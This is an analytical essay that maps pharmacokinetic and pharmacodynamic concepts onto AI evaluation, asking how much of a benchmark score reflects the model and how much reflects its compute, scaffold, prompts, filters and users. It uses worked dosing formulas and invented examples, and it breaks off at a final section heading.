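# Pharmacokinetics, pharmacodynamics and AI evaluation: can what a model can do be separated from what a deployment delivers?

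## What do pharmacologists and AI evaluators each want to separate?

Pharmacology has two main branches. Pharmacokinetics (PK) studies how the body takes in, distributes, breaks down and gets rid of a drug, and pharmacodynamics (PD) studies the effects on the body once a given amount of the drug has arrived. People who test AI models have a similar problem. A test result depends both on what the model can do and on the computing time, instructions, software and tools that the tester supplied, and evaluators would like to know how much of the result to credit to each. No published AI evaluation appears to have applied the pharmacologists' split in full, so whether it would be useful there is an open question.

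### From dose to effect

When a person swallows a tablet, the drug crosses the gut wall into the blood, a process called absorption. The blood carries it first to the liver, where enzymes may destroy part of it before it reaches the rest of the body. Distribution is the spread of the remainder into the tissues, which is faster in organs with a rich blood supply. Metabolism is the chemical breakdown of the drug, mostly in the liver, and elimination is its removal, for instance in urine. These four processes, abbreviated ADME, together determine the exposure, which is the concentration of drug in the body over time.

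Holford, in *Pharmacodynamic principles and the time course of immediate drug effects*, describes pharmacokinetics as the science linking dose to concentration and pharmacodynamics as the science linking concentration to effect. Concentration connects dose to effect, though it is harder to observe than either. *Food–Drug Interactions with Fruit Juices* treats the whole PK/PD relationship as one between exposure and response, where the response may be a cure, a toxic reaction or both.

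Each link in the chain has a standard formula. When a patient takes a drug at regular intervals, the level in the blood climbs until the body removes the drug as fast as it absorbs it. Open Education Alberta's *Steady-state concentration* defines the steady state by this balance, and the first formula follows from it:

C = F × dose / (CL × T)

Here C is the average concentration, T is the time between doses, and CL is the clearance, the volume of blood plasma that the body clears of the drug per hour. F is the bioavailability, the fraction of the dose that reaches the bloodstream. An injection into a vein puts the whole dose in the bloodstream, so its F is 1. To find F for a tablet, pharmacologists compare the total exposure from equal doses given by tablet and by injection into a vein.

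The second formula, for the step from concentration to effect, is the sigmoid Emax model. In the form that *Designs for the simultaneous inference of concentration–response curves* gives, it reads:

E = E0 + Emax × C^h / (EC50^h + C^h)

E is the effect, and E0 is the effect with no drug. Emax is the most the drug can add to E0, and EC50 is the concentration at which it adds half of Emax. The Hill exponent, h, sets how steeply the effect rises around EC50.

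With h = 1, the curve has a physical basis. A drug acts by binding to receptors, molecules in the body that set off a response, and a standard result from chemistry gives the share of receptors the drug occupies at each concentration. Zou, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Application of Pharmacokinetic-Pharmacodynamic Modeling in Drug Delivery*, derive the Emax curve from this result by assuming that the effect is proportional to that share. According to Holford, the physiologist Hill added the exponent by trial and error in 1910, because oxygen binds to haemoglobin more steeply than the simple curve allowed. Emax is an extrapolation, since the curve reaches its maximum only at an infinite concentration. With h = 1, a drug at ten times the EC50 produces only about 90% of Emax.

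Suppose a patient takes 100 mg every 10 hours, with F = 0.5 and a clearance of 5 litres per hour. The body absorbs 50 mg every 10 hours, or 5 mg per hour, and the average concentration settles at 5 / 5 = 1 mg/L. If EC50 is also 1 mg/L, with h = 1 and E0 = 0, the effect is 1 / (1 + 1), or half of the maximum. If a better coating then doubles F to 1, the concentration rises to 2 mg/L and the effect to 2 / (1 + 2), or 67% of the maximum, though the drug is chemically the same. Grapefruit juice similarly raises F for certain medicines by blocking an enzyme in the gut wall that breaks them down.

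The table works out some other changes to the same starting case.

| Change from the starting case | Average concentration | Effect, as a share of Emax |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 mg/L | 50% |
| Bioavailability doubles to 1 | 2 mg/L | 67% |
| Clearance halves to 2.5 L/h | 2 mg/L | 67% |
| Dose rises to 400 mg | 4 mg/L | 80% |
| Another drug, with an EC50 of 0.5 mg/L | 1 mg/L | 67% |

(The sums treat the concentration as constant at its average. Real levels rise and fall between doses, and because the curve bends, the true average effect is a little lower.)

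Three of the rows end at 67%, so a doctor who saw only the effect could not tell whether the drug was better absorbed, more slowly cleared or more potent. A blood sample would identify the more potent drug, because its concentration is the only one of the three that stays at 1 mg/L.

The distinction between PK and PD differs from the distinction between drug and body, because PK and PD each depend on both. Clearance, part of PK, depends on the molecule and the patient's liver and kidneys. The effect at a given concentration, part of PD, depends on the molecule and the patient's receptors. Zou and colleagues separately distinguish drug-specific from physiological quantities within both PK and PD. They count clearance and receptor affinity as drug-specific, and blood flow, enzyme levels and the lifespan of cells as physiological.

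### What the split is good for

This distinction is most plainly useful when a treatment fails, because pharmacologists can ask whether too little of the drug arrived or whether enough arrived and did nothing. Too little drug calls for a larger dose, a different tablet or an injection, while a drug that does nothing even at an ample concentration needs replacing. Drug developers sort their failures this way. According to *Gaps and paths forward in cancer pharmacology and translational research*, poor pharmacokinetics and other unsuitable drug properties were a large contributor to failure in the 1990s, whereas classical ADME and development problems account for only 10–15% of failures today. The article partly attributes this decline to earlier and more rigorous testing of those properties. Developers could hardly have targeted that testing so well without knowing whether drugs were failing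 because too little arrived or because they had no effect.

The split also lets pharmacologists make predictions about doses that nobody has tried. Holford's method works backwards from the effect a doctor wants to the concentration that produces it, and then to the dose. For 80% of the maximum effect in the example above, the Emax formula gives a concentration of four times the EC50, or 4 mg/L, and the PK formula converts that to 400 mg every 10 hours. Raising the effect from 50% to 80% therefore takes four times the dose, whereas extending the first result in a straight line would have predicted 80% from 160 mg.

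The same calculation works for new patients. If kidney disease halves a patient's clearance, the usual 100 mg will produce 2 mg/L, and a 50 mg dose will restore the intended level. The doctor doesn't need a new trial of the drug's effect, as long as the illness hasn't changed the patient's response to a given concentration and the effect doesn't change how the body handles the drug. *Population pharmacokinetics of benznidazole in neonates, infants and children* reports a similar calculation for a drug against Chagas disease, a parasitic infection. For a fixed dose of 7 mg per kilogram a day, the researchers used each child's weight and estimated clearance to compare the expected concentrations across children.

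Some drug effects can be explained only by combining pharmacokinetics and pharmacodynamics. Several common heart drugs leave the blood within hours but still work when patients take them once a day. Holford explains this with the shape of the Emax curve. At ten times the EC50, a drug produces about 90% of its maximum effect, and removing half of the drug reduces that effect by less than a tenth. If the patient starts at the EC50, removing half of the drug reduces the effect from 50% to 33% of the maximum. The body removes the drug at the same rate in both cases, so pharmacokinetics alone would not have predicted the difference.

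How far such predictions extend depends on what the model represents. Świerczek (2026), in *Mechanism-Based Pharmacokinetic and Pharmacodynamic Modeling*, says that models representing the biology between exposure and response can extrapolate to untested doses, schedules and populations, and contrasts them with curves merely fitted to data. Two formulas with well-fitted constants may describe one trial perfectly and still fail to predict the response in the next group of patients.

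### What goes into an AI score

AI evaluators mostly work with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed marking schemes that let people compare AI systems. The score usually appears beside a model's name as if it belonged to the model alone, but a model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that somebody has to run. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, which combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

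A request to plan a holiday illustrates most of the terms. The text a user types, such as "four days in Lisbon for two, under €600", is the prompt. The model's work in producing an itinerary is inference. Inference compute is the amount of computation the model may use for the job, which evaluators often count in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With little compute the itinerary may stop on the second day, while a larger amount lets the model draft a plan, calculate that it costs €700 and start again. Web search and a calculator would be tools. The software that passes the model's search requests to the web, stores its notes on the budget and determines when the job is done is the scaffold, also called a harness.

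A benchmark for trip planning might contain two hundred requests and a marking scheme. An evaluator is doing elicitation when they rewrite the prompt, raise the token limit and repair a broken search tool to see the best itineraries the model can produce.

These surroundings can affect a model's score more than anything else. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,319 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Verma kept the weights, prompts and marking rule the same and changed only the maximum answer length. The share of problems the model got right rose from 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens to 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

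The model had clearly not learned arithmetic in between, and Verma checked the effect of the limit directly by counting how many answers ran into it. All of them did at eight tokens, and 0.2% did at 1,024. The count is like a blood test on a patient whose medicine seems useless, since it shows that at eight tokens the model ran out of room before it could finish its answers. The score at 256 tokens is harder to interpret. It was 51.55%, but the limit cut off 59.2% of the answers, so the score reflects both the model's skill at arithmetic and the length of its working. Accuracy also depends on the marking. It ranged from 54.59% to 90.37% when Verma kept one set of outputs fixed and changed only the rule for picking out the final answer.

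No careful evaluator would choose a limit as extreme as eight tokens, and many ordinary choices affect scores far less. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, reports a trial of different prompts and sampling settings on a 198-question science test. Scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance on so few questions. But on a benchmark of software repairs, changing only the scaffold moved the score of GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, by up to 11%. The article also reports that several companies that host open models returned empty or cut-off replies, and some enforced a lower token limit than they advertised, so a fault in the service would be scored as a wrong answer from the model.

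Evaluators usually use elicitation to guard against scores that are too low. The UK's AI Security Institute gives its researchers a checklist for bringing out a model's full capabilities, which covers designing prompts, building scaffolds, using tools properly and fixing glaring failures. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that measure and evaluate AI, includes elicitation experiments among the steps of an automated evaluation. However, evaluators can't be sure they have brought out everything a model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which used a single scaffold and a deliberately simple method of using more tokens, presents its results as a conservative lower bound on what extra compute can achieve. Common standards are also new, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments from the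 American standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

The person planning the holiday has none of the evaluator's arrangements. She may be using a free version with a smaller token allowance and no web search, and she may forget to mention the budget. Capability is what the model can do under stated conditions of use. Delivery is everything between the model and the outcome, including compute, scaffold, safety filters and the user herself. If her itinerary is poor, a benchmark score from a well-equipped laboratory does not show whether the cause was capability or delivery. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

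Evaluators run tests for different purposes, and the sensible design depends on the purpose. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) advises evaluators judging the underlying model to run it in several scaffolds and report how much the conclusions change. Those judging a product can leave the scaffold as it is, because it is part of what they are testing. Epoch AI makes a similar distinction, recommending one standard scaffold for comparing models and the leading commercial products for finding out what the best systems can do.

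*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) notes that studies routinely report gains from scaffolds but rarely establish how much of a gain comes from the scaffold and how much from the underlying model. Its test framework, Corral, runs each model in each scaffold on a fixed set of tasks so that the two contributions can be estimated separately. They are easy to separate if a scaffold adds about the same amount to every model, but Epoch AI found that scaffolds matter most for weaker models.

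## What are the drug, the dose and the body in an AI evaluation?

Pharmacologists can tell pharmacokinetics from pharmacodynamics because they agree in advance on which molecule is the drug, how much of it the patient took, and where the product ends and the patient begins. AI evaluators have to choose a counterpart for each. There are two sensible ways to choose, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same chatbot.

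### The task reading and the person reading

In the task reading, the model is the drug, the deployment is the body, and success at a task is the effect. This reading suits someone who wants to know how much of a benchmark score is due to the model. In the person reading, the AI's output is the drug, the user is the body, and the effect is a change in the user's beliefs, decisions or health. Evaluators already make a similar division. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) excludes studies that treat AI assistance as an intervention and measure its effect on people, which it calls impact evaluations.

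Suppose a woman with a cold has taken paracetamol tablets and a cold remedy that also contains paracetamol, and she asks a medical chatbot whether she can take two more tablets. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) tested eight models on consumer dosing questions, which each model had to answer with yes, no or ambiguous. Such a test ends with the model's answer, but the woman also has to mention the cold remedy, read the reply and follow it.

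In an invented example with 100 such users, the model would advise 90 correctly if it had all the facts. Only 60 of them receive correct advice, because the other 30 forget to mention the cold remedy. Of the 60, 45 read and understand the advice, and 30 follow it.

In the task reading, the users are part of the deployment, so the whole fall from 90 to 30 is pharmacokinetic, because most of the model's ability never reached the task. In the person reading, the dose is the 60 pieces of correct advice and the exposure is the 45 that users understood. The fall from 60 to 45 is still pharmacokinetic, but the fall from 45 to 30 is pharmacodynamic, because those users understood the advice and it didn't change what they did. *Overview of Pharmacokinetics* (Le, 2026) includes "postreceptor effects" in pharmacodynamics, meaning whatever follows once the drug has bound to its target. A user's reaction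 to advice she has understood is a fair counterpart.

The difference matters for improving the chatbot, because a clearer layout might help only the 15 people who never took in the advice. The 15 who understood it and took the tablets anyway may need a better explanation of the danger, or help from a pharmacist.

### Earlier uses of the comparison

The mapping that comes closest to complete is for digital therapeutics, programs that treat conditions such as depression or migraine. Lakhan (2025), in *Introducing Digital Pharmacometrics*, defines the dose as the sessions a doctor prescribes and the exposure as what the patient actually experiences. Absorption is downloading and starting the program, metabolism is tailoring its content to the patient, and excretion is the decline in use. Lakhan treats the patient's trust as a pharmacokinetic factor that raises or lowers exposure, much as bioavailability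 does. The article is an editorial without trial data, and Lakhan works for a company that develops such treatments.

Meyer, Betz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Usage Time*, accept the comparison with drugs but object to treating time spent in a program as the dose. They separate four stages: using the program, working through its exercises properly, learning the skill, and applying it in daily life. Only the last produces the benefit, and the program's usage records cannot show it. Three of the four authors work for GAIA, which develops such programs, so they may welcome the conclusion that low usage need not mean failure. But *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) gives some independent support. Among 107 people who set goals with a chatbot, conversation length had almost no correlation with later progress (r = 0.09). Conversation length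 varied for many reasons, so this is weaker evidence than a trial that assigned lengths at random.

The two schemes for digital therapeutics differ on where the effect begins. Lakhan counts changes in behaviour, such as new routines, as part of the effect, along with changes in symptoms. Meyer and colleagues define the effect as the improvement in health and place applying the skill in daily life before it. If the woman with the cold leaves the tablets in the packet, her decision is an effect in Lakhan's scheme but only a step towards an effect in Meyer's. The boundary between pharmacokinetics and pharmacodynamics in the person reading therefore depends on which outcome the evaluator picked.

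Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made the most rigorous use of the reading in which the person is the body. They used steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes, to produce five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The strength of the steering was the dose. In randomised trials, 2,028 people each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 had a single session. People found the moderately warm versions most appealing, so appeal rose with the dose and then fell. Kirk and colleagues compare their method to dose-response studies in pharmacology. In a separate study with 297 people, they checked that stronger steering produced proportionally more relationship-seeking behaviour,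 which is close to checking a drug's concentration before measuring its effect. However, they use "exposure" to mean repeated sessions, which a pharmacologist would call the dosing schedule.

Other steering research treats the model as the patient. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, steered the same models in ordinary chat and inside a scaffold with tools, and estimated the EC50, the steering strength that produces half of the full effect, in each setting. Gemma-3-12B's EC50 in the scaffold was 62% of its EC50 in chat, whereas Llama-3.1-8B's was about 21% higher in the scaffold. Researchers had previously summarised such differences by dividing the effect in the scaffold by the effect in chat at a single strength. In all five cases that Pinto could score, that ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others, so the ratio at one strength could not show whether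 potency or efficacy had changed. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) also describes a "therapeutic window" between steering too weak to matter and steering so strong that the output collapses.

*Instruction Capacity* (2026) comes closer to the task reading, though it doesn't use pharmacological terms. It gives models a growing number of text-replacement rules and defines their capacity as the load at which the share of correct replacements falls to a set level, such as 50%. This load is an EC50 on a falling curve. No published work appears to have separated how much of a model's behaviour reaches a task from how the task responds to the behaviour that reaches it.

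### The mapping, row by row

The table below is therefore a proposal. Its pharmacological concepts are standard, and a few entries for the person reading are adapted from Lakhan and from Meyer and colleagues.

| Pharmacology | Task reading | Person reading | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | The model | The output a user receives | Well for output. Less well for models, whose boundaries are unclear |
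| Body | The deployment, including the user | The user | Fairly well, though engineers can rebuild a deployment |
| Dose | Inference compute, or number of attempts | Amount of output, or the strength of some trait in it | Fairly well. Extra compute isn't just more of the same |
| Absorption | The full request reaches the model and the full answer comes back | The user reads and understands the output | Well |
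| Distribution | The model's work spreads across the steps of a task | The user applies the output in different situations | Poorly. Neither has a fixed set of "tissues" |
| Metabolism | A scaffold rewrites output, or a filter removes it | The user summarises or misremembers it | Well for filters, loosely for the rest |
| Elimination | Early text drops out of the model's working memory | The user forgets, or stops using the product | Poorly for tasks, fairly well for people |
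| Exposure | Model behaviour that reaches the task | Output that the user takes in | Well in principle, but hard to measure |
| Bioavailability (F) | Share of the model's behaviour that gets through | Share of the output that the user takes in | Poorly for tasks, because there is no equivalent of an injection |
| Effect | Task success | Changed belief, decision or health | Well |
| EC50 | Exposure that gives half the maximum success | Exposure that gives half the maximum change | Well, if the curve levels off |
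| Emax | Highest success rate that more exposure can bring | Largest change that more exposure can bring | Fairly well, though a new scaffold may raise the ceiling |
| Operational efficacy (τ) | How well a given model suits a given task | How strongly a given kind of output affects a given user | Well |

Bioavailability is the weakest row for an evaluator, and also the one they would most like to use. Dividing the product's score by the best score anyone has obtained from the model in a laboratory is a flawed estimate of it, for two reasons. First, a better scaffold may later beat the reference score, whereas no tablet can deliver more than the whole dose. Second, the calculation divides effects when it should divide exposures. In the earlier worked example, a better coating doubled F from 0.5 to 1 but raised the effect only from 50% to 67% of the maximum. Dividing those effects gives 75%,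 although the true bioavailability of the poorer tablet was 50%. An evaluator who has only scores would make the same mistake, and would need something like Verma's count of cut-off answers to avoid it.

Operational efficacy fits well because pharmacologists treat it as depending on both the drug and the tissue. As Fruit of Preterition's *PKPD as Systems Theory* explains, the same molecule can produce a full response in a tissue with many receptors and only a partial one in a tissue with few. In the task reading, the task corresponds to the tissue. A model may solve nearly every algebra problem but few geometry problems, however much compute it has.

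### Where the parts of a deployment belong

In the task reading, inference compute is the obvious dose, since an evaluator can raise it step by step and plot the score. But tokens are not interchangeable the way milligrams of a drug are, because the thousandth token of a model's working may correct a mistake in the hundredth. The score can therefore keep rising because later tokens improve on earlier ones, rather than because the model has used more of the same thing.

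A prompt that only makes the request clear is like an ingredient that helps the body absorb a drug, while a prompt that contains the solution adds an active ingredient of its own. Tools also add an active ingredient, so a model with a calculator is better understood as two drugs taken together than as one drug that the body absorbs well. The scaffold passes some of the model's output to the next step, discards some and rewrites some, much as the blood carries a drug and the liver breaks it down. The scaffold also calls the model again with the results, which has no equivalent for a tablet.

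Where a safety filter fits in the analogy depends on how it is built. A separate program that blocks certain replies acts like the liver, which breaks down part of a swallowed dose before it reaches the rest of the body. A user who finds wording that gets past the program raises the exposure, as grapefruit juice does for some medicines. If the developer has instead trained the model to refuse, the refusal is in the weights and is part of the drug. Access rules apply before either kind of filter and determine who can use the model and how much, as prescribing rules do for medicines. User skill is pharmacokinetic in this reading, since a person who doesn't mention the cold remedy keeps the model's ability from reaching the task.

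If the body is the person using the model, then the compute, scaffold, tools and filters help make the drug, because they shape the output before the user sees it. User skill remains part of the body, but the user also writes the prompt, so she helps make the drug she takes. Pharmacology has no standard way to account for this.

### New drug, new tablet or changed body?

Drug regulators have written definitions to help them tell when a product has become a different drug. The American Code of Federal Regulations (2024) defines an active ingredient as a component intended to supply the pharmacological activity, and every other component as inactive. The drug product is the finished tablet, capsule or solution. A new coating changes the drug product but not the active ingredient. Asking which component supplies the activity also works for some changes to an AI product, but not for others.

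Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that it alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it can't be removed like a filter. Fine-tuning is therefore more like changing a drug's molecule than changing a pill's coating, though very light fine-tuning may change little that matters.

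A system prompt is text that a product's operator places before every conversation. In the drug analogy, "Answer in plain English" is a coating, while a table of maximum paracetamol doses is an active ingredient, because it may supply the fact the user needs. One of the prompts in *Can I Take Another Dose?* falls in between, because it gives the model a method but no facts about any medicine. It is a reminder to check the drug's strength, earlier doses, the time since the last one, the total over 24 hours and whether any information is missing.

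With retrieval, software searches a database and adds relevant passages to the prompt. Lin distinguishes information in the weights, in the prompt and in external stores. Retrieval moves information from an external store to the prompt. If a passage contains the answer, the database is a second drug. If the model must still work out the answer from several passages, the two drugs act together and their contributions are hard to separate.

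A reasoning mode lets the model write out long working before it answers. Switching it on is mainly an increase in dose if the weights stay the same, but if the switch sends the request to different weights, the user gets a different drug under the same brand name.

Except for fine-tuning, each of these changes could equally be a change in the body, because the body is the deployment in the task reading. Medicine avoids this difficulty because the manufacturer makes the whole product that the patient swallows. An AI product's surroundings also keep changing after launch. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) describes surveillance studies that check whether an AI medical device still performs safely as clinical practice and patient populations change.

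### Three rules for drawing the line

An evaluator can use at least three rules to separate the drug from its delivery. Under a weights rule, the drug is the set of weights and everything else is delivery. Under a control rule, the drug is whatever one party, usually the developer, controls. Under a test rule, the drug is whatever the evaluator holds fixed while varying the rest.

Suppose a hospital offers patients a medical chatbot. On 100 dosing questions, the model's weights score 62 with a plain prompt. Adding the developer's system prompt and reasoning mode raises the score to 74, and adding the hospital's database raises it to 85. When patients ask the questions in their own words, the score falls to 58. These numbers are also invented.

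| Rule | What counts as the drug | Capability | Difference credited to delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The weights, with a plain prompt | 62 | −4 |
| Control, seen from the developer | Weights, system prompt and reasoning mode | 74 | −16 |
| Test, with only the patients' wording varied | The hospital's complete chatbot | 85 | −27 |

Patients get the same chatbot in every row, yet its "capability" ranges from 62 to 85. Under the weights rule, delivery loses only 4 points, because a 23-point gain from the additions offsets most of the 27-point loss from the patients' wording. A hospital that saw only the 4-point loss might conclude that patients were asking their questions well enough.

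European regulators combine the weights rule with the control rule. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose AI says that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A summary by the law firm Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), says that fine-tuning by the original developer never creates a new model. The same training run could therefore produce a new model at the hospital and an update to the old one at the developer. That is reasonable for assigning legal duties, which depend on who did the work, but it would be an odd way to measure a model's ability.

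The test rule is the most useful for interpreting a particular test, because readers can check it against the design. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) ran nine models as research agents in 20 simulated settings, with three budgets for buying experiments. Every model had the same harness, instructions and sandbox (a sealed computing environment). Readers can therefore credit differences in score at a given budget to the models, but only as they perform in that harness. *Can I Take Another Dose?* also varied the prompt, so readers can see whether a model's result holds when the instructions change.

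The disadvantage is that two tests with different fixed parts measure different capabilities, even if both reports use the same model name. Carro and colleagues address this by listing a system's identity conditions, such as its architecture, version and any fine-tuning, separately from its operational context, which includes tools, settings and the inference budget. A reader with both lists can choose which parts to treat as fixed for the decision at hand.

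A hospital choosing a chatbot should probably treat the whole product as one unit. Someone deciding whether it is safe to publish a model's weights has more reason to use the weights rule, because anyone who downloads them can discard the system prompt and attach a different database. The 62 from the plain prompt would still be the wrong number for that decision, because the same weights scored 85 with the hospital's additions and might score higher with someone else's. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability as a number that caps the score models will achieve in a particular deployment setting. So even an evaluator who cares only about the weights has to specify what else will run with them.

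## Does a model have a capability apart from the setup it runs in?

A drug's effect depends on both the drug and the tissue, and pharmacologists usually explain this with the operational model of agonism. It is a useful starting point for AI because it separates the drug's contribution, which is the same in every tissue, from the contribution of each tissue. It also explains why two unequal drugs can look the same in a test.

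### How a tissue changes what a drug can do

An agonist is a drug that switches on the receptors it binds to. Black and Leff (1983), in *Operational Models of Pharmacological Agonism*, described its action with one curve for binding and another for the response. Randáková, Nelic and Jakubík (2023), in *A critical re-evaluation of the slope factor of the operational model*, derive the model step by step, starting with the density of occupied receptors:

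occupied = R × A / (A + K_A)

A is the concentration of the drug, and R is the density of receptors in the tissue. K_A, the measure of affinity, is the concentration at which the drug occupies half of the receptors, so a low K_A means tight binding. The response, E, then depends on how many receptors the drug has occupied:

E = E_m × occupied / (occupied + K_E)

E_m is the largest response the tissue can give to any drug, whereas Emax in the earlier formula was the most that one particular drug could add. K_E is the density of occupied receptors that produces half of E_m. A drug that activates its receptors strongly has a low K_E, because it needs only a few occupied receptors to produce that response.

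The operational efficacy, τ, is R / K_E. Substituting the binding formula into the response formula gives:

E = E_m × τ × A / ((τ + 1) × A + K_A)

At very high concentrations, K_A stops mattering and the response approaches τ / (1 + τ) of the tissue's maximum. The software company GraphPad explains τ as the inverse of the share of receptors that a drug must occupy to produce half of the tissue's maximum response. If τ is 10, the drug must occupy a tenth of the receptors, and if τ is 1, it must occupy all of them. Burgueño, Pujol and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Complementary Scale of Biased Agonism for Agonists with Differing Maximal Responses* that τ combines the tissue's supply of receptors with the drug's ability to activate them.

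Suppose two drugs bind equally tightly, but the weaker has a τ of 1 and the stronger a τ of 2. In another tissue with 100 times as many receptors, their τ values would be 100 and 200.

| Tissue | Measure | Weaker drug | Stronger drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | τ | 1 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Largest effect, as a share of E_m | 50% | 67% |
| Ordinary | Concentration that gives half of the drug's largest effect | K_A / 2 | K_A / 3 |
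| 100 times the receptors | τ | 100 | 200 |
| 100 times the receptors | Largest effect, as a share of E_m | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| 100 times the receptors | Concentration that gives half of the drug's largest effect | K_A / 101 | K_A / 201 |

In the tissue with more receptors, a pharmacologist who measured only the maximum effect would see almost no difference between the drugs, even though the stronger drug needs only about half the concentration to produce the same effect.

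Jakubík, Randáková and colleagues (2019, *Applications and limitations of fitting of the operational model*) grew five cell lines in which the density of one receptor varied about thirteenfold. Cells with more receptors responded more strongly and at lower drug concentrations, although the drugs bound equally tightly in every line. Some tissues have far more receptors than they need for a strong response. Buchwald (2019, *A Receptor Model With Binding Affinity, Activation Efficacy, and Signal Amplification Parameters*) cites the guinea pig gut, which responds almost fully to histamine when only 2% of its receptors are occupied.

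An easy benchmark can hide differences between AI models in the same way. Two models that solve 50% and 67% of a set of hard problems might solve 99.0% and 99.5% of an easy set. An evaluator with only the easy set would call them equal. As with the drugs, the models might still differ in how much inference compute they need.

A scaffold can also produce ties by doing most of the task itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares scaffolds that leave more or less of a record-cleaning job to the model. When the scaffold handled every critical step and the models only filled in templates, average scores were highest and the differences between models disappeared. When the models had to do everything, the differences returned, but the weakest models' scores then reflected both bad decisions and simple failures to write out the cleaned records. Unlike extra receptors,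 which amplify a drug's effect, the fullest scaffold replaces the model's work. An evaluator who sees only the scores can't tell whether the scaffold amplified the model's work or replaced it.

*Harness-Bench* (2026), which ran ten models in seven harnesses, has some evidence of a similar ceiling. On one measure, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (a correlation of −0.73). The correlation was +0.16 when only full marks counted, so lenient marking may partly explain why strong models appeared steadier.

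### The argument for an ability in the weights

Many evaluators would still say that a model has abilities of its own, which a poor setup merely hides. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give the most careful version of this idea. Roughly, they hold that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". An argument from their account to a capability that belongs to the weights alone needs four premises:

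1. The same weights can fail at a task in one setup and succeed at it in another.
2. A failure in one setup therefore doesn't show that the weights lack the ability.
3. A model has the ability if there is at least one setup in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries".
4. Whether such a setup exists depends only on the weights and the task.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. Verma's small model, for instance, did not get better at arithmetic when its token limit rose. Harding and Sharadin compare such cases to a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries and who keeps that skill in a badly lit room, even though he can't use it there.

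A capability that stays the same from test to test is also useful for prediction. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines a capability as a hidden property of a system that explains and predicts its success across tasks. Under this definition, success depends on how the system's level of capability compares with the task's difficulty, so an evaluator can predict results on tasks that nobody has run. However, the definition applies to a system, which may include a scaffold as well as weights.

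### What counts as trying, and with what help?

Harding and Sharadin say a model "tries" to add two numbers if adding is the best explanation of its output. They do not claim that models have intentions. One test is to change the question. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34, and stay the same when the question is reworded. A model instructed to reply "57" to everything gets 23 + 34 right but fails this test. The evaluator discards outputs that fail the test and scores the rest.

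The test helps distinguish refusal from inability. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly makes a model try less often, without changing how often it succeeds when it does try. But if a model refuses 98 of 100 dangerous questions and answers the other two correctly, its 100% success rate rests on only two attempts, which Harding and Sharadin accept is weak evidence. They also discuss a model whose training worked so well that no prompt could make it try. Their definition might still credit that model with the ability, although most people would say the training had removed it.

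The third premise also does not limit how much help a setup may provide. Almost any model could succeed if the prompt contained the answer. The test for trying excludes that case, because the model would repeat the supplied answer even if the numbers in the question changed. But the test does not exclude a model that passes the numbers to a calculator. Its answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes, so the model passes even though the calculator did the addition.

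Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its weights and architecture and treat everything else as background conditions. They describe this boundary as largely a convention, and they suggest treating a model with a very complex scaffold as a new model. An evaluator therefore has to state which aids are allowed. Whether a suitable setup exists depends on that list as well as on the weights, so the fourth premise fails. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) avoids the problem by including the conditions in its definition. It defines a capability as average performance above a baseline, over a stated range of questions and prompts, that survives small changes to both.

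The "at least one setup" standard also loses information. Both drugs in the earlier example reach 99% of the maximum in some tissue, so both count as fully effective. Similarly, two models would both count as having an ability even if one needed far more help than the other.

"Reliably" also needs a number. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability when its chance of success, under a fixed compute budget, passes a chosen threshold. An example adapted from *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) shows that the choice of threshold can change which model appears more capable. Two models each make four attempts at ten tasks, and each succeeds in 24 of its 40 attempts. The steady model solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four, so it can do six tasks whether the threshold is one success in four attempts or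 four in four. The erratic model solves nine tasks at least once but none every time, so it can do nine tasks under the first threshold and none under the second.

How often a model must succeed to count as capable depends on the use. A hospital would want its chatbot to answer a dosing question correctly every time, while someone worried about a model giving instructions for a weapon might reasonably consider one success in a hundred attempts enough.

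### The case for testing the whole system

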